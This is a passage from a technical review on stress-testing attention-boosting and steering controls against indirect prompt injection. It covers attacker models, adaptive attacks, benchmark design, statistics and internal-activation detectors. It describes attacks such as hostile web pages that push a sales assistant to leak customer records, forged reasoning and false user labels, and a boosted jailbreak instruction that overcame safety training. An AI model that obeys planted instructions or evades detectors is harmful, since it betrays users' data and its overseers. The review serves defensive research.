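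The safest approach is to record where every token came from while assembling the prompt, and to ignore any markers in outside text. A tester can then convert the tokens at the boosted positions back into text and check that it matches the approved instruction exactly. Learned per-source gates, such as those of Shilov and colleagues, also need a correct record of where each token came from.

### When the boost itself depends on the text

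InstABoost adds the same amount to every marked token, whatever the page contains, while the amount SEKA adds depends on the key and the query. Li, Niu and colleagues found the directions for $P$ by comparing the keys of the same passages alongside relevant and irrelevant questions. At run time, SEKA enlarges the part of each marked key that lies along those directions.

In the first worked example, the privacy rule's key is (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose $P$ keeps only the first two entries and $g$ equals 1. The query (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the rule a logit of 2, which SEKA raises to 3. The query (−1, −1, 3, 3) also gives the rule a logit of 2, but SEKA lowers it to 1. The same edit can help or harm the rule, depending on a query that untrusted text may have influenced. This example is invented, and Li, Niu and colleagues found large benefits on ordinary tasks. But to use the share formula with SEKA,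 a tester has to measure the boost for each token and query instead of assuming a constant $e^B$.

A variant called AdaSEKA blends four sets of directions according to the query at the last token of the prompt. Earlier text in the prompt can influence that query, which is another way for context to change the edit applied to the model.

SEKA's results also illustrate why a marked span should be small. An attention boost works only by favouring some tokens over others. In one test, the model had to find an answer in one of 30 passages. Models often miss answers in the middle of a long context, and boosting the middle passages helped considerably. Boosting all 30 made this problem slightly worse.

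### How much harder a boost makes an attack

A larger share of attention doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instruction. To relate attention to instruction-following, Guardieiro and colleagues use a simplified model in which the context consists of if–then rules. At each step, the model finds the rules whose conditions hold and adds up their conclusions, weighted by attention, to update a list of established facts. The instruction contains $m$ of the applicable rules, and all other text contains $k$. Although $m$ and $k$ now count rules, they are used in the same way as before because the theory gives every applicable rule the same logit.

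Suppose a hostile rule tries to erase an established fact or to force in a fact that nothing supports. Let $\kappa$ be the strength of its push and $\mu$ a fixed scale for each rule's contribution. Ignoring a small error term, the attack can succeed only if

$$\kappa \ge \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{m e^B + k}{\mu}$$

Dividing by the same expression without a boost gives the factor by which the hostile push must grow:

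$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, a fourfold boost makes this factor 1.6 when there are four competing rules, but only 1.23 when there are 12. The competing rules also include a record of each step the model has already taken, so the benefit shrinks as the answer gets longer. With five instruction rules and 1,000 competing ones, the factor is about 1.01.

The result is different for an attack that cancels an instruction rule, so that its conclusion never takes effect. This is closest to a web page that stops the privacy rule from working. The attack then needs

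$$\kappa \ge e^B - \frac{m e^B + k}{3\mu}$$

Here, more competing text makes the attack easier. The required push falls to zero when $k$ reaches $e^B(3\mu - m)$. If $m$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 8, this happens at 23 competing rules without a boost and at 92 with a fourfold boost. Beyond that point, dilution alone may stop the rule from working. A fourfold boost lets the rule withstand four times as much competing text.

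The proofs assume that every applicable rule has the same logit and that the logits of all other rules are lower by more than the boost. An attacker can break the first assumption by finding words that match the query unusually well. The theory is better suited to predicting the direction of a change's effect than to setting a safe value for $B$. Guardieiro and colleagues checked its main predictions on a model trained to solve synthetic logic problems. As they increased $B$, it took more repetitions of a hostile suffix to erase facts or suppress rules. Accuracy on problems without the suffix fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

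### Results on ordinary tasks and jailbreaks

Guardieiro and colleagues then compared the methods on 15 tasks using Llama 3 8B, tuning InstABoost and SpotLight separately for each task. The figures are average success rates, with the number of tasks of each type in brackets.

| Task type | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion (6) | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
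| Seeking power or wealth (4) | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Jailbreaking (2) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Question answering (2) | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Reducing toxicity (1) | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

InstABoost was the most consistent of the three, although it did no better than the plain instruction on question answering or toxicity. Its advantage varied more on Gemma 7B, where it raised success on open-ended wealth-seeking questions from 38% to 84% but made little difference on the matching power-seeking questions (34%, against 36% for the instruction alone).

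The jailbreak result shows a risk of boosting, though it is easy to misread as evidence of safety. In these two tasks, the boosted instruction told the model to answer even if the answer might be harmful, and success meant that a classifier judged the answer harmful. InstABoost succeeded on 64% of requests in one set and 52% in the other, while the same instruction never worked without a boost. These rates may overstate how much usable help the model gave, since in both published sample answers it merely spoke as if it were the person making the request. Even so, the boost often overcame the model's safety training, so the model might obey an injected command inside the marked span that it would normally refuse.

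Boosting a safety instruction can make a model refuse more harmful requests. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a system prompt that listed forbidden topics, then sent them harmful requests with jailbreak wording. Boosting the instruction with SpotLight increased refusals by an average of 6.2%. This is encouraging for the privacy rule, since the boosted instruction was competing with text written to defeat it. But the hostile text came from the user rather than a web page, and the attackers hadn't adapted it to SpotLight.

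Too strong a boost makes a model neglect the task. In the same experiments, PASTA caused two of the seven models to refuse every harmless question. Raising SpotLight's target made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded similar. Guardieiro and colleagues instructed a model to answer sadly and asked it to define art. With SpotLight at a target of 0.4, the model described its sadness and never answered the question. InstABoost still produced a relevant answer when it multiplied the instruction's weight by 19. A tester should therefore measure benign utility at every dose, including whether the answer uses the page it is supposed to summarise.

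### What is known about injection

There appears to be no published test of PASTA, SpotLight, InstABoost or SEKA against indirect prompt injection. Shilov and colleagues cite PASTA and InstABoost as earlier work, but compare their own defence with two other defences. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) proposes, as future work, boosting system instructions while suppressing conflicting user instructions.

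The closest comparison comes from Zeng and colleagues, who tested conflicts between the system prompt and the user. They note that InstABoost doesn't by itself make a model follow the right order of authority. Their method, V-Steer, enlarges the values of the system prompt's tokens and shrinks those of the conflicting user text. It raised the rate at which models followed the system prompt from below 18% to as much as 92%, and did better than attention steering. Changing one token's value doesn't change the contributions of the other tokens, whereas boosting attention to one token reduces the weight on all the others. Hostile text can still weaken V-Steer through dilution, because it can reduce the attention weight by which the model multiplies each enlarged value.

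A study of automatic grading, *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), used injected text, but its defences were extra sentences in the prompt, not attention boosts. Three such sentences reduced attention to the injected instruction by 28% to 54.5%. The sentence that received the most attention did not necessarily suppress the attack best. One suggested reason is that some defences have little chance to affect how the model first interprets the injection, however much attention they receive later. The share formula can show that boosted text no longer receives much of the model's attention, but a high share doesn't prove that the attack will fail.

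Good results on a fixed set of attacks wouldn't prove it either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested Spotlighting, which is unrelated to SpotLight but has a similar aim. Spotlighting uses markers and an added instruction to help the model distinguish untrusted text from its instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Attention boosts may resist attacks better because they act on the model more directly than a sentence in the prompt does, but testing this requires adaptive attacks.

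## Designing the stress test

The share formula can predict how much attention a hostile page takes from the privacy rule, but the tester has to run the attack to find out whether the model then leaks customer records. Before the test, the tester should decide what the attacker can write and know, what counts as success, which runs to compare, what to measure, how many attempts to allow and which cases to hold back. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily favour the control without meaning to.

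### What the attacker can write and know

In the privacy example the attacker writes a whole web page, but many attackers can write much less. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested browser agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker could open an issue or post a comment, but couldn't change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The team criticises tests that give the attacker control of the entire page, because someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers directly, without hijacking an agent.

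Attackers also differ in what they know. A black-box attacker can only submit text and observe some of the results. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to the text would make a chosen output more likely. White-box tests matter more for internal controls than for most defences, because companies mostly install these controls on open models.

Black-box attackers can be given very different amounts of information. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learns only how often a planted text worked, which a thief who plants false payment details could learn by counting the payments that arrive. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) was a public contest to hijack a simulated email assistant. Entrants knew how the defences worked and which stages each of their submissions had passed, but not the system prompt. In *AutoPI*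 (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), the attacker reads the user's request and everything the agent visibly does. Damianakis and Psounis allowed this much access to expose remaining weaknesses, so their success rates don't estimate how often attacks would work in practice.

Russinovich's white-box tests covered both an attacker who knows the exact steering vector and one who knows only how to rebuild it. If an attack works only with the exact vector, the control depends partly on keeping that vector secret.

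### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker writes the hostile text in advance. An adaptive attacker tries it against the defended model, sees what happens and revises it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a small Qwen model. Averaged over the defences they tried, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap probably overstates the benefit of adapting, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 picked for being vulnerable. But the benefit can be large: Ma and colleagues report that one filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, while adapted attacks got through 28.0% of the time.

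People can adapt too. *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attack attempts and succeeded against all 13 models.

An adaptive attack can also fail because the search is poor. Russinovich ran gradient-based searches, two of which did no better than plain injections, and treated this as a limit of the searches, not as proof of robustness. A useful check is to run the same search with the control off. If the search can't beat a plain injection then either, its failure against the control isn't evidence that the control is robust.

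Even a good search may miss a whole type of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 adaptive attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in just 36% when the attacker used only forged conversation turns. A tester should therefore report the types of attack tried as well as the success rate.

### Defining a successful attack

The attacker's goal should be one that a program can check, such as sending a customer record to an outside address. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks the final state of simulated inboxes, calendars and bank accounts. It does not use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

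It also helps to record each step towards the attacker's goal. In Evtimov and colleagues' early results, agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16–86% of cases but finished the attacker's task in only 0–17%. The team later called this "security by incompetence". A company that relied on it could lose its protection by upgrading to a more capable model. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) counted the two steps of data theft separately. GPT-4 fetched the private data in 32.7% of cases and, when it did, sent the data to the attacker 97.7% of the time.

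An attack's measured success rate can depend on whether malformed outputs are counted. Zhan and colleagues' main figures leave them out. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed without a control. With the control on, half of the outputs are garbled, and 10 of the other 50 attacks succeed. The success rate falls from 20% to 10% of all attempts but stays at 20% of usable outputs. The tester needs both figures to see that the control reduced successful attacks only by breaking the assistant.

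### The comparison runs

The tester should run the model with the control on and off, on both clean and hostile pages. A third set of pages should contain added harmless text that matches the attack in length, format and position. In this invented example, the tester runs the sales assistant on 500 requests in each condition and counts the answers that break the privacy rule.

| Text added to the page | Control off | Control on | Effect of the control |
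|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1% | −3 points |
| Harmless | 5% | 3% | −2 points |
| Hostile | 40% | 44% | +4 points |

The control helps on clean pages and does harm under attack. The difference between its two effects is

$$(44 - 40) - (1 - 4) = 7 \text{ points}$$

Harmless text accounts for only one of those points, so most of the reversal depends on the hostile text's content rather than the extra length.

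A low rate under attack would not rule out this problem. If a more robust model breaks the rule in 3% of attacks with the control on but only 1% with it off, the control has tripled the rate.

Some of the harmless text should contain ordinary instructions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that real pages are full of useful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying. Including them helps the tester distinguish a control that reacts to hostile instructions from one that reacts to any instruction.

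A dummy control is another useful comparison. For a steering vector, the dummy is a random vector of the same size, which Russinovich also tried. For an attention boost, it could be the same boost applied to unrelated words. If the dummy works equally well, the benefit doesn't come from the particular direction or words the engineers chose.

A stress test with an adaptive attacker should include two comparisons. The first runs the same hostile text with the control on and off, to isolate the control's effect on that text. The second lets the attacker adapt separately to the system with the control and the system without it, with the same number of attempts for each. This shows how much the control protects the system once attackers have responded to it.

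### Measuring what the assistant does

Debenedetti et al. report three rates. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted. He et al. define utility under attack more loosely, requiring only that the agent complete the user's task. Under their definition, an assistant that writes a good summary but also leaks the records would count as a success, which Debenedetti et al.'s definition rules out.

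The tester should also count how often the assistant does nothing, because a model that never calls a tool can't email records to anyone but is useless as an assistant. Russinovich rejects any setting that makes a model fail to act more often than it did without the control.

### Security gained by dropping content

An assistant can also complete its task and resist the attack, yet leave out part of what it was supposed to read. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects this. In one case, the model has to list every university in a text, and a planted sentence asks which state Stanford is in. A hijacked model answers the question. A model that treats the sentence as data adds Stanford to its list, while a model that discards the sentence leaves Stanford out. Measures of attack success can't distinguish the last two outcomes.

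Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of outputs that don't obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share that don't drop it. They ran 1,168 examples on 48 combinations of models, settings and defences, and no combination scored highly on both. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but 47.8% security. After training with SecAlign, which teaches a model to ignore instructions in data, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

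These figures overstate the defence's drawbacks, because a hijacked answer can still count towards fidelity. A better measure is what Hermon and colleagues call safe processing, the share of outputs that handle the planted text as data without obeying it. SecAlign increased this share from 57.1% to 70.1%. It also increased the share that dropped the text, from 3.5% to 29.0%.

Defences with similar security can differ greatly in how often they make a model drop text that the task requires. In the cases where the smaller Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the planted text without a defence, the model with SecAlign handled the text correctly in 54.0% and dropped it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, which adds specially trained tokens to the prompt, it handled the text correctly in 26.8% and dropped it in 60.3%. An attention boost could also make a model drop text, so a tester should plant text that the task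 requires the model to keep.

Training can reduce the trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of the smaller model to prefer handling planted text as data over dropping it, and dropping it over obeying it. On editing tasks it had never trained on, the model dropped the planted text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. They didn't test adaptive attacks, which might reverse some of this gain.

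How much dropping is acceptable depends on the costs. If $C_{\text{sec}}$ is the cost of a hijack and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of losing a harmless passage, Hermon and colleagues show that a system choosing between keeping and dropping a passage should drop it when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

If leaking the records is 99 times as bad as losing a passage, the sales assistant should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the reverse is true, as it might be for a translation service, the threshold is 99%.

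### Recording what happens inside the model

Internal records can suggest why a control failed. For an attention boost, the tester should record the total attention weight on the trusted rule, on the planted text and on everything else, at the position where the model is about to answer or choose a tool. Separate totals for each head are best, because an average over thousands of heads can hide a large change in a few. If the rule loses as much attention to harmless text as to hostile text, a likely cause is that the added length dilutes attention. If the planted text gains attention when the tester switches the control on, the control may be drawing attention to it.

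For a steering vector, the tester should record the projection, which measures how far an activation $h$ lies along the vector $v$:

$$p = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The tester can divide $p$ by its standard deviation on ordinary text to compare it with the dose, which Russinovich sets in similar units. If ordinary text averages zero on this scale and a planted sentence scores 6, a control that subtracts 4 leaves the sentence at 2. That is still above the average for ordinary text, so the dose may be too small. If the control depends on a detector, the tester should also record the detector's score and whether it fired.

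These records show only that the attention change and the failure happened together. To test whether the change caused the failure, the tester can repeat the freeze test with the hostile text in place.

### Small samples

Suppose that none of 52 attacks succeeds. The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a measured rate, has an upper 95% limit in this case of

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{52 + 3.84} \approx 0.07$$

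where $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96. The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 7%. To bring the limit below 1%, the tester would need 381 trials without a success. Two successes in 52 give a range of 1.1% to 13.0%.

This calculation assumes the trials are independent, which benchmark cases often aren't. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, so one unusually vulnerable request affects 62 of them. The tester should group cases that share a request or page when calculating the range.

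Comparing two rates takes even more data. In the privacy example, with 500 separate requests per condition, the 4-point rise under attack has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 7-point difference between the control's effects with and without an attack has a margin of 6.4 points. The tester could conclude that the control works less well under attack, but not that it does harm.

Running the same 500 cases with the control on and off can help distinguish a real effect from chance. A rise from 40% with the control off to 44% with it on means 20 more violations. If the control prevented 10 violations and caused 30, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time. If it prevented 90 and caused 110, the rise would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

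### Repeated attempts

Real attackers can try more than once, and a single page may reach many users' assistants. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 2% per attempt, that chance is 64% over 50 attempts. At 7%, the upper limit for zero successes in 52, it is 97%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same formula and cautions that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty.

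The effect of repeating an attack depends on how much the cases differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every case has a 2% risk, or that one case in 50 always fails and the rest never do. Fifty attempts per case would break 64% of cases in the first situation but only 2% in the second. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes US government tests in which repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every case had carried the same 57% risk, two independent attempts would already have reached 82%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. A tester should therefore repeat each case and report a separate success rate for each one.

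The test plan should also state what counts as a successful attack. An attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it will succeed in all ten only about 0.1% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that published success rates can drop sharply when the same attack has to pass repeated evaluations.

### Holding back test cases

Engineers should choose the dose, layers and marked words using one set of cases, then test those settings once on another set without changing them. Russinovich followed this rule, and a version that had won every comparison during development did worse in the final test. The final cases should use different pages, wordings and attack templates, because a random split can put near-copies in both sets. Even in Russinovich's study, 12 of 52 cases in one test set differed from a development template only by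 letter case or a single space.

These restrictions apply to the defender. An adaptive attacker should be free to work on the final cases, because real attackers can respond to a control after its release.

### Ready-made test sets

Six public test sets supply many of the tasks and attacks a tester needs.

| Test set | Built by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Debenedetti and colleagues | 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks, paired with attacker goals to make 629 cases |
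| InjecAgent | Zhan and colleagues | 1,054 short cases that begin just after the agent has read the planted text |
| LLMail-Inject | Abdelnabi and colleagues | 208,095 different attack emails from a contest with 839 participants |
| WASP | Evtimov and colleagues | 21 attacker goals for browser agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit |
| AgentDyn | Li, Wen and colleagues | 60 open-ended tasks and 560 cases, with helpful instructions in outside text |
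| AutoDojo | Ma and colleagues | Tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with attacks adapted to the defended agent |

AgentDojo is the most common test, but Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence that ignores every outside instruction can therefore score well on it. On AgentDyn, where the agent must follow some of those instructions, two filters reduced the share of tasks completed to almost zero. *ceLLMate* (2025) criticises WASP as a weak test of defences because its fixed attacks rarely achieve their final goal. The LLMail-Inject emails are a harder test. Fewer than 5% of attacks in older tests succeeded against Meta's version of SecAlign, but 32% of these emails did.

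All six measure what the agent does. To test an internal control, the tester still has to add the matched harmless text and the recordings from inside the model.

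## Testing with prompt injection: attention, roles and detectors

A stress test shows whether a planted instruction makes the sales assistant leak customer records, but not what the instruction changes inside the model. Researchers have closely studied two such changes. Attention moves from the real instruction to the planted one, and the model's activations represent the planted text as though the user had written it. Either change could be used to switch on an internal control if it appears reliably when an attack is about to succeed.

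### Attention moves to the injected instruction

In *Attention Tracker* (2024), Hung, Ko and colleagues measured how much the last token of a prompt attends to the original instruction, because the model computes the first word of its answer from that position. In certain attention heads, an injection sharply reduced this attention and shifted it to the injected instruction, which they call the distraction effect. In Llama 3 8B, the types of attack that succeeded more often also caused a larger shift.

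To find the affected heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, made a second copy of each with a stock injection added, and compared the two sets. They kept a head only if

$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - 4\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction. About 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed, or roughly three out of 1,024. Their detector, Attention Tracker, averages the attention to the instruction over these heads and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

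Studies of detectors usually report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless pages score 0.5 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold will cause.

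On two collections of short prompts, Attention Tracker scored 0.97 to 1.00 with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its score depended heavily on which attention heads it used. On one collection, it scored 0.99 with a few selected heads in Llama 3 8B, but 0.82 when it averaged over every head.

*Important You should give me full credits!* found a similar shift when a student's answer contained an injected demand for a high grade. The measurements come from Qwen3-4B and average over all its layers and heads. Each sentence of the grading rubric normally received between 0.005 and 0.015 of the attention. The injection lowered attention to the rubric by about 0.001, five times the drop elsewhere in the prompt, and received more attention than the rubric itself. The team then tried three added warnings:

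| Warning | Attention to the warning | Attention to the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 0.021 |
| Before the answer: treat it as data | 0.073 | 0.0095 |
| After the answer: check it for hostile content | 0.071 | 0.0151 |
| After the answer: a final rule on grading | about 0.090 | 0.0143 |

The first two warnings received almost the same attention, but the injection received about a third less attention with the first than with the second. The first warning's position may explain this, since only a warning before the answer can change the keys and values that the model computes for the injection. The warnings also differed in wording, so this one case study can't separate the effect of position from that of wording.

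### The attention signal weakens in agent tasks

Agents read tool results that are much longer and more structured than the prompts Hung and colleagues tested. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran Attention Tracker on the same five models and confirmed its average AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts. The average fell to 0.89 on attack emails from LLMail-Inject, 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to chance.

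In Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo case contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it detects attacks only from falling attention. Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that gives every head its own positive or negative weight. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo cases, but only 0.62 when trained on the synthetic sentences that Attention Tracker uses.

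The AgentDojo results come from only 51 cases in two applications, so the figures could change considerably with more data. Even so, heads chosen on short prompts may not be the right ones in an agent. The same caution applies to attention boosts such as PASTA, which also act on selected heads.

### How a model represents who is speaking

Ye and colleagues attribute prompt injection to what they call role confusion. They argue that the model judges who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, and much less by its role tag, such as "user" or "tool". The model therefore gives a command on a web page the user's authority if the command sounds like the user.

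Testing this requires a measure of the role that the model perceives. The team took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in turn in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They then trained a linear probe to predict the tag from the model's activations. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only what the tag itself changed. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could have relied on style instead, because user messages and tool results are written differently. A text's "Userness" is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role.

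They then applied the probes to real user messages wrapped in tool tags. Across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, these messages still had an average Userness of 76–88%, and the probability the probes assigned to the tool role never exceeded 20%. Although the probes were trained on tags alone, they responded mostly to style, which the author of a web page can choose.

The later a passage appeared in the context, the less the model represented it as system text, and adding real system tags did not change this. So if the engineers repeat the privacy rule after a long web page to bring it closer to the answer, the model may give the repeated rule less authority than the original.

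To relate Userness to behaviour, Ye and colleagues inserted the same command, to upload a secret file, into random web pages. They surrounded it with 212 templates, some of which falsely labelled the text as coming from the user. They measured Userness only on the command's own words. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the highest. Templates with this false label made up 24% of the total, but all of the top 5% by Userness.

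Forged reasoning showed the same pattern in chat. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the model represented the forgery more strongly as its own reasoning. When the team reworded the forgeries to remove the model's characteristic style but keep their arguments, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

### Does the perceived role cause the attack to succeed?

These results show that perceived role predicts success, but not that it causes success. A template might raise Userness and separately make the model more likely to comply.

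Ye defended the causal claim in a reply to a replication by Mogford. The command never changed, and the model processed it before producing any output. A hidden third factor would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false declarations and also affect compliance. Ye argued that any such factor is either perceived role or part of it. Economists use similar reasoning, called instrumental variables, when they can't manipulate a cause directly but can manipulate something that influences it.

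The argument requires that the template affect compliance only through perceived role. That is hard to guarantee, because the template's words stay in the context and the model can attend to them directly when it generates its next action.

A more direct test changes the activations and leaves the text alone. Mogford ran this test on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful questions, each paired with forged reasoning in its original style and in a plain rewording. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's reading but had little effect on how often the attack succeeded. When both versions had a reading of about 0.93, the attack succeeded 25% of the time with the plain version and 75% with the styled one.

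This result is inconclusive as evidence against role confusion, because the steering set-up may have been too weak to detect any cause. As a positive control, Mogford used a vector built from the difference between successful and refused attacks. It should have changed the success rate, but it also had little effect, moving the plain version from 25% to 19% and the styled version from 75% to 62%.

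Mogford then copied the activations of the plain version into runs of the styled version. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. The copying may therefore have stopped the attack by disrupting the model, regardless of what role the copied activations represented.

Another experiment on gpt-oss-20b, in July 2026, used a command hidden in a web page instead of forged reasoning in a chat. The experimenters recorded the model's activations on the same command after a false user declaration and after a tool declaration, and used the average difference as a steering vector. Adding the vector to the command in a tool-declared page raised attack success from near 0 to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from the command in a user-declared page reduced success to almost 0. They made 50 attempts at each steering strength, and 20 at each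 strength with a random vector for comparison.

With 50 attempts, a rate of 80% has a 95% range of about 67–89%, so chance can't explain the rise. The main uncertainty is what the vector contains. It captures everything that differs between the two declarations, which could include a general tendency to obey as well as perceived authorship. The random vector rules out the vector's size alone as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a general tendency to obey. The vector also differs from Mogford's, which came from the probe's weights, and the direction that best predicts a role may not be the one that changes behaviour.

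The effect may not extend to every model. Russinovich found that steering along the user–tool direction changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B. This is one reason to test each model separately before using a role vector as a control.

The layer also matters. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether the same sentence was an instruction to follow or text to summarise. They reversed the link between role and quotation marks at test time so the probes couldn't rely on formatting. The probes still reached an AUROC of about 0.92 on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

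One experiment on the Qwen model used pairs of prompts that called for different tools, and copied the part of the activation along the role direction from one prompt to the other. At layers 8 to 16 this never changed the model's choice of tool, but at layers 18 to 22 it changed 82–98% of 100 choices. Because the prompts differed in the tool requested and not in who was speaking, the experiment shows more about where the model is sensitive to this direction than about the effect of role. In a separate test with attacks, an edit along the role direction at layer 24 reduced the attacks' success rate from 46% to 26% without harming ordinary tasks. A control may therefore not be able to use the signal at every layer where a detector can read it.

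### Detecting attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A signal that has no causal effect could still be a useful trigger for a control, but the detector that reads it would need to respond to attacks that would otherwise succeed. A detector that catches only failed attacks would switch the control on when the model didn't need it.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each model, they used 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 harmless ones in the same format. They counted an attack as successful if the response materially followed the injected instruction, which gave 800 successes on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They calculated AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, comparing each group with the same harmless prompts.

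| Signal | What it measures | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention leaving the instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | How far outside text resembles system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
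| J-lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful attacks on both models, while PIShield was the best detector of failed ones. Their overall AUROCs on Qwen don't show this difference, because they were almost identical at 0.794 and 0.793. If attackers improved until every attack succeeded, and the scores within each group stayed the same, Attention Tracker's AUROC would rise to 0.949 and PIShield's would fall to 0.637.

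Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to detect and easy for the model to reject, while a subtle one might leave a weaker trace but influence the answer more. The exposure probe complicates this account because it favoured successful attacks, even though its training labels recorded only whether an injection was present. Detecting an injection also doesn't ensure that the model resists it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which the exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took no defensive action.

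Differences in wording could explain part of the pattern. To get more successful attacks, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that all contained the same added text. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector could have scored well there by responding to the added text. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where Attention Tracker shows a similar gap, so the added text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

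*BASIS* (2026) makes the same distinction with two probes trained on attention patterns, one for the presence of an injection and one for a successful breach. According to Gupta and Tembey, the presence score separated attacked from clean prompts perfectly on six models. Among attacked prompts, it predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on breaches. An engineer who wants a control to respond to likely breaches should therefore train the detector on breaches.

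Attention Tracker's good results here don't contradict its near-failure on AgentDojo. Gupta and Tembey used one format, which clearly marked the task and the block of external content. Kawasaki and Lee used long tool results and older, smaller models. A company whose assistant reads long tool results should give more weight to the AgentDojo result, despite its small sample.

### What probes learn in place of the injection

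A probe learns whatever separates the examples in its training data. If attacked and clean examples also differ in length, position or formatting, the probe can score well without detecting the injection.

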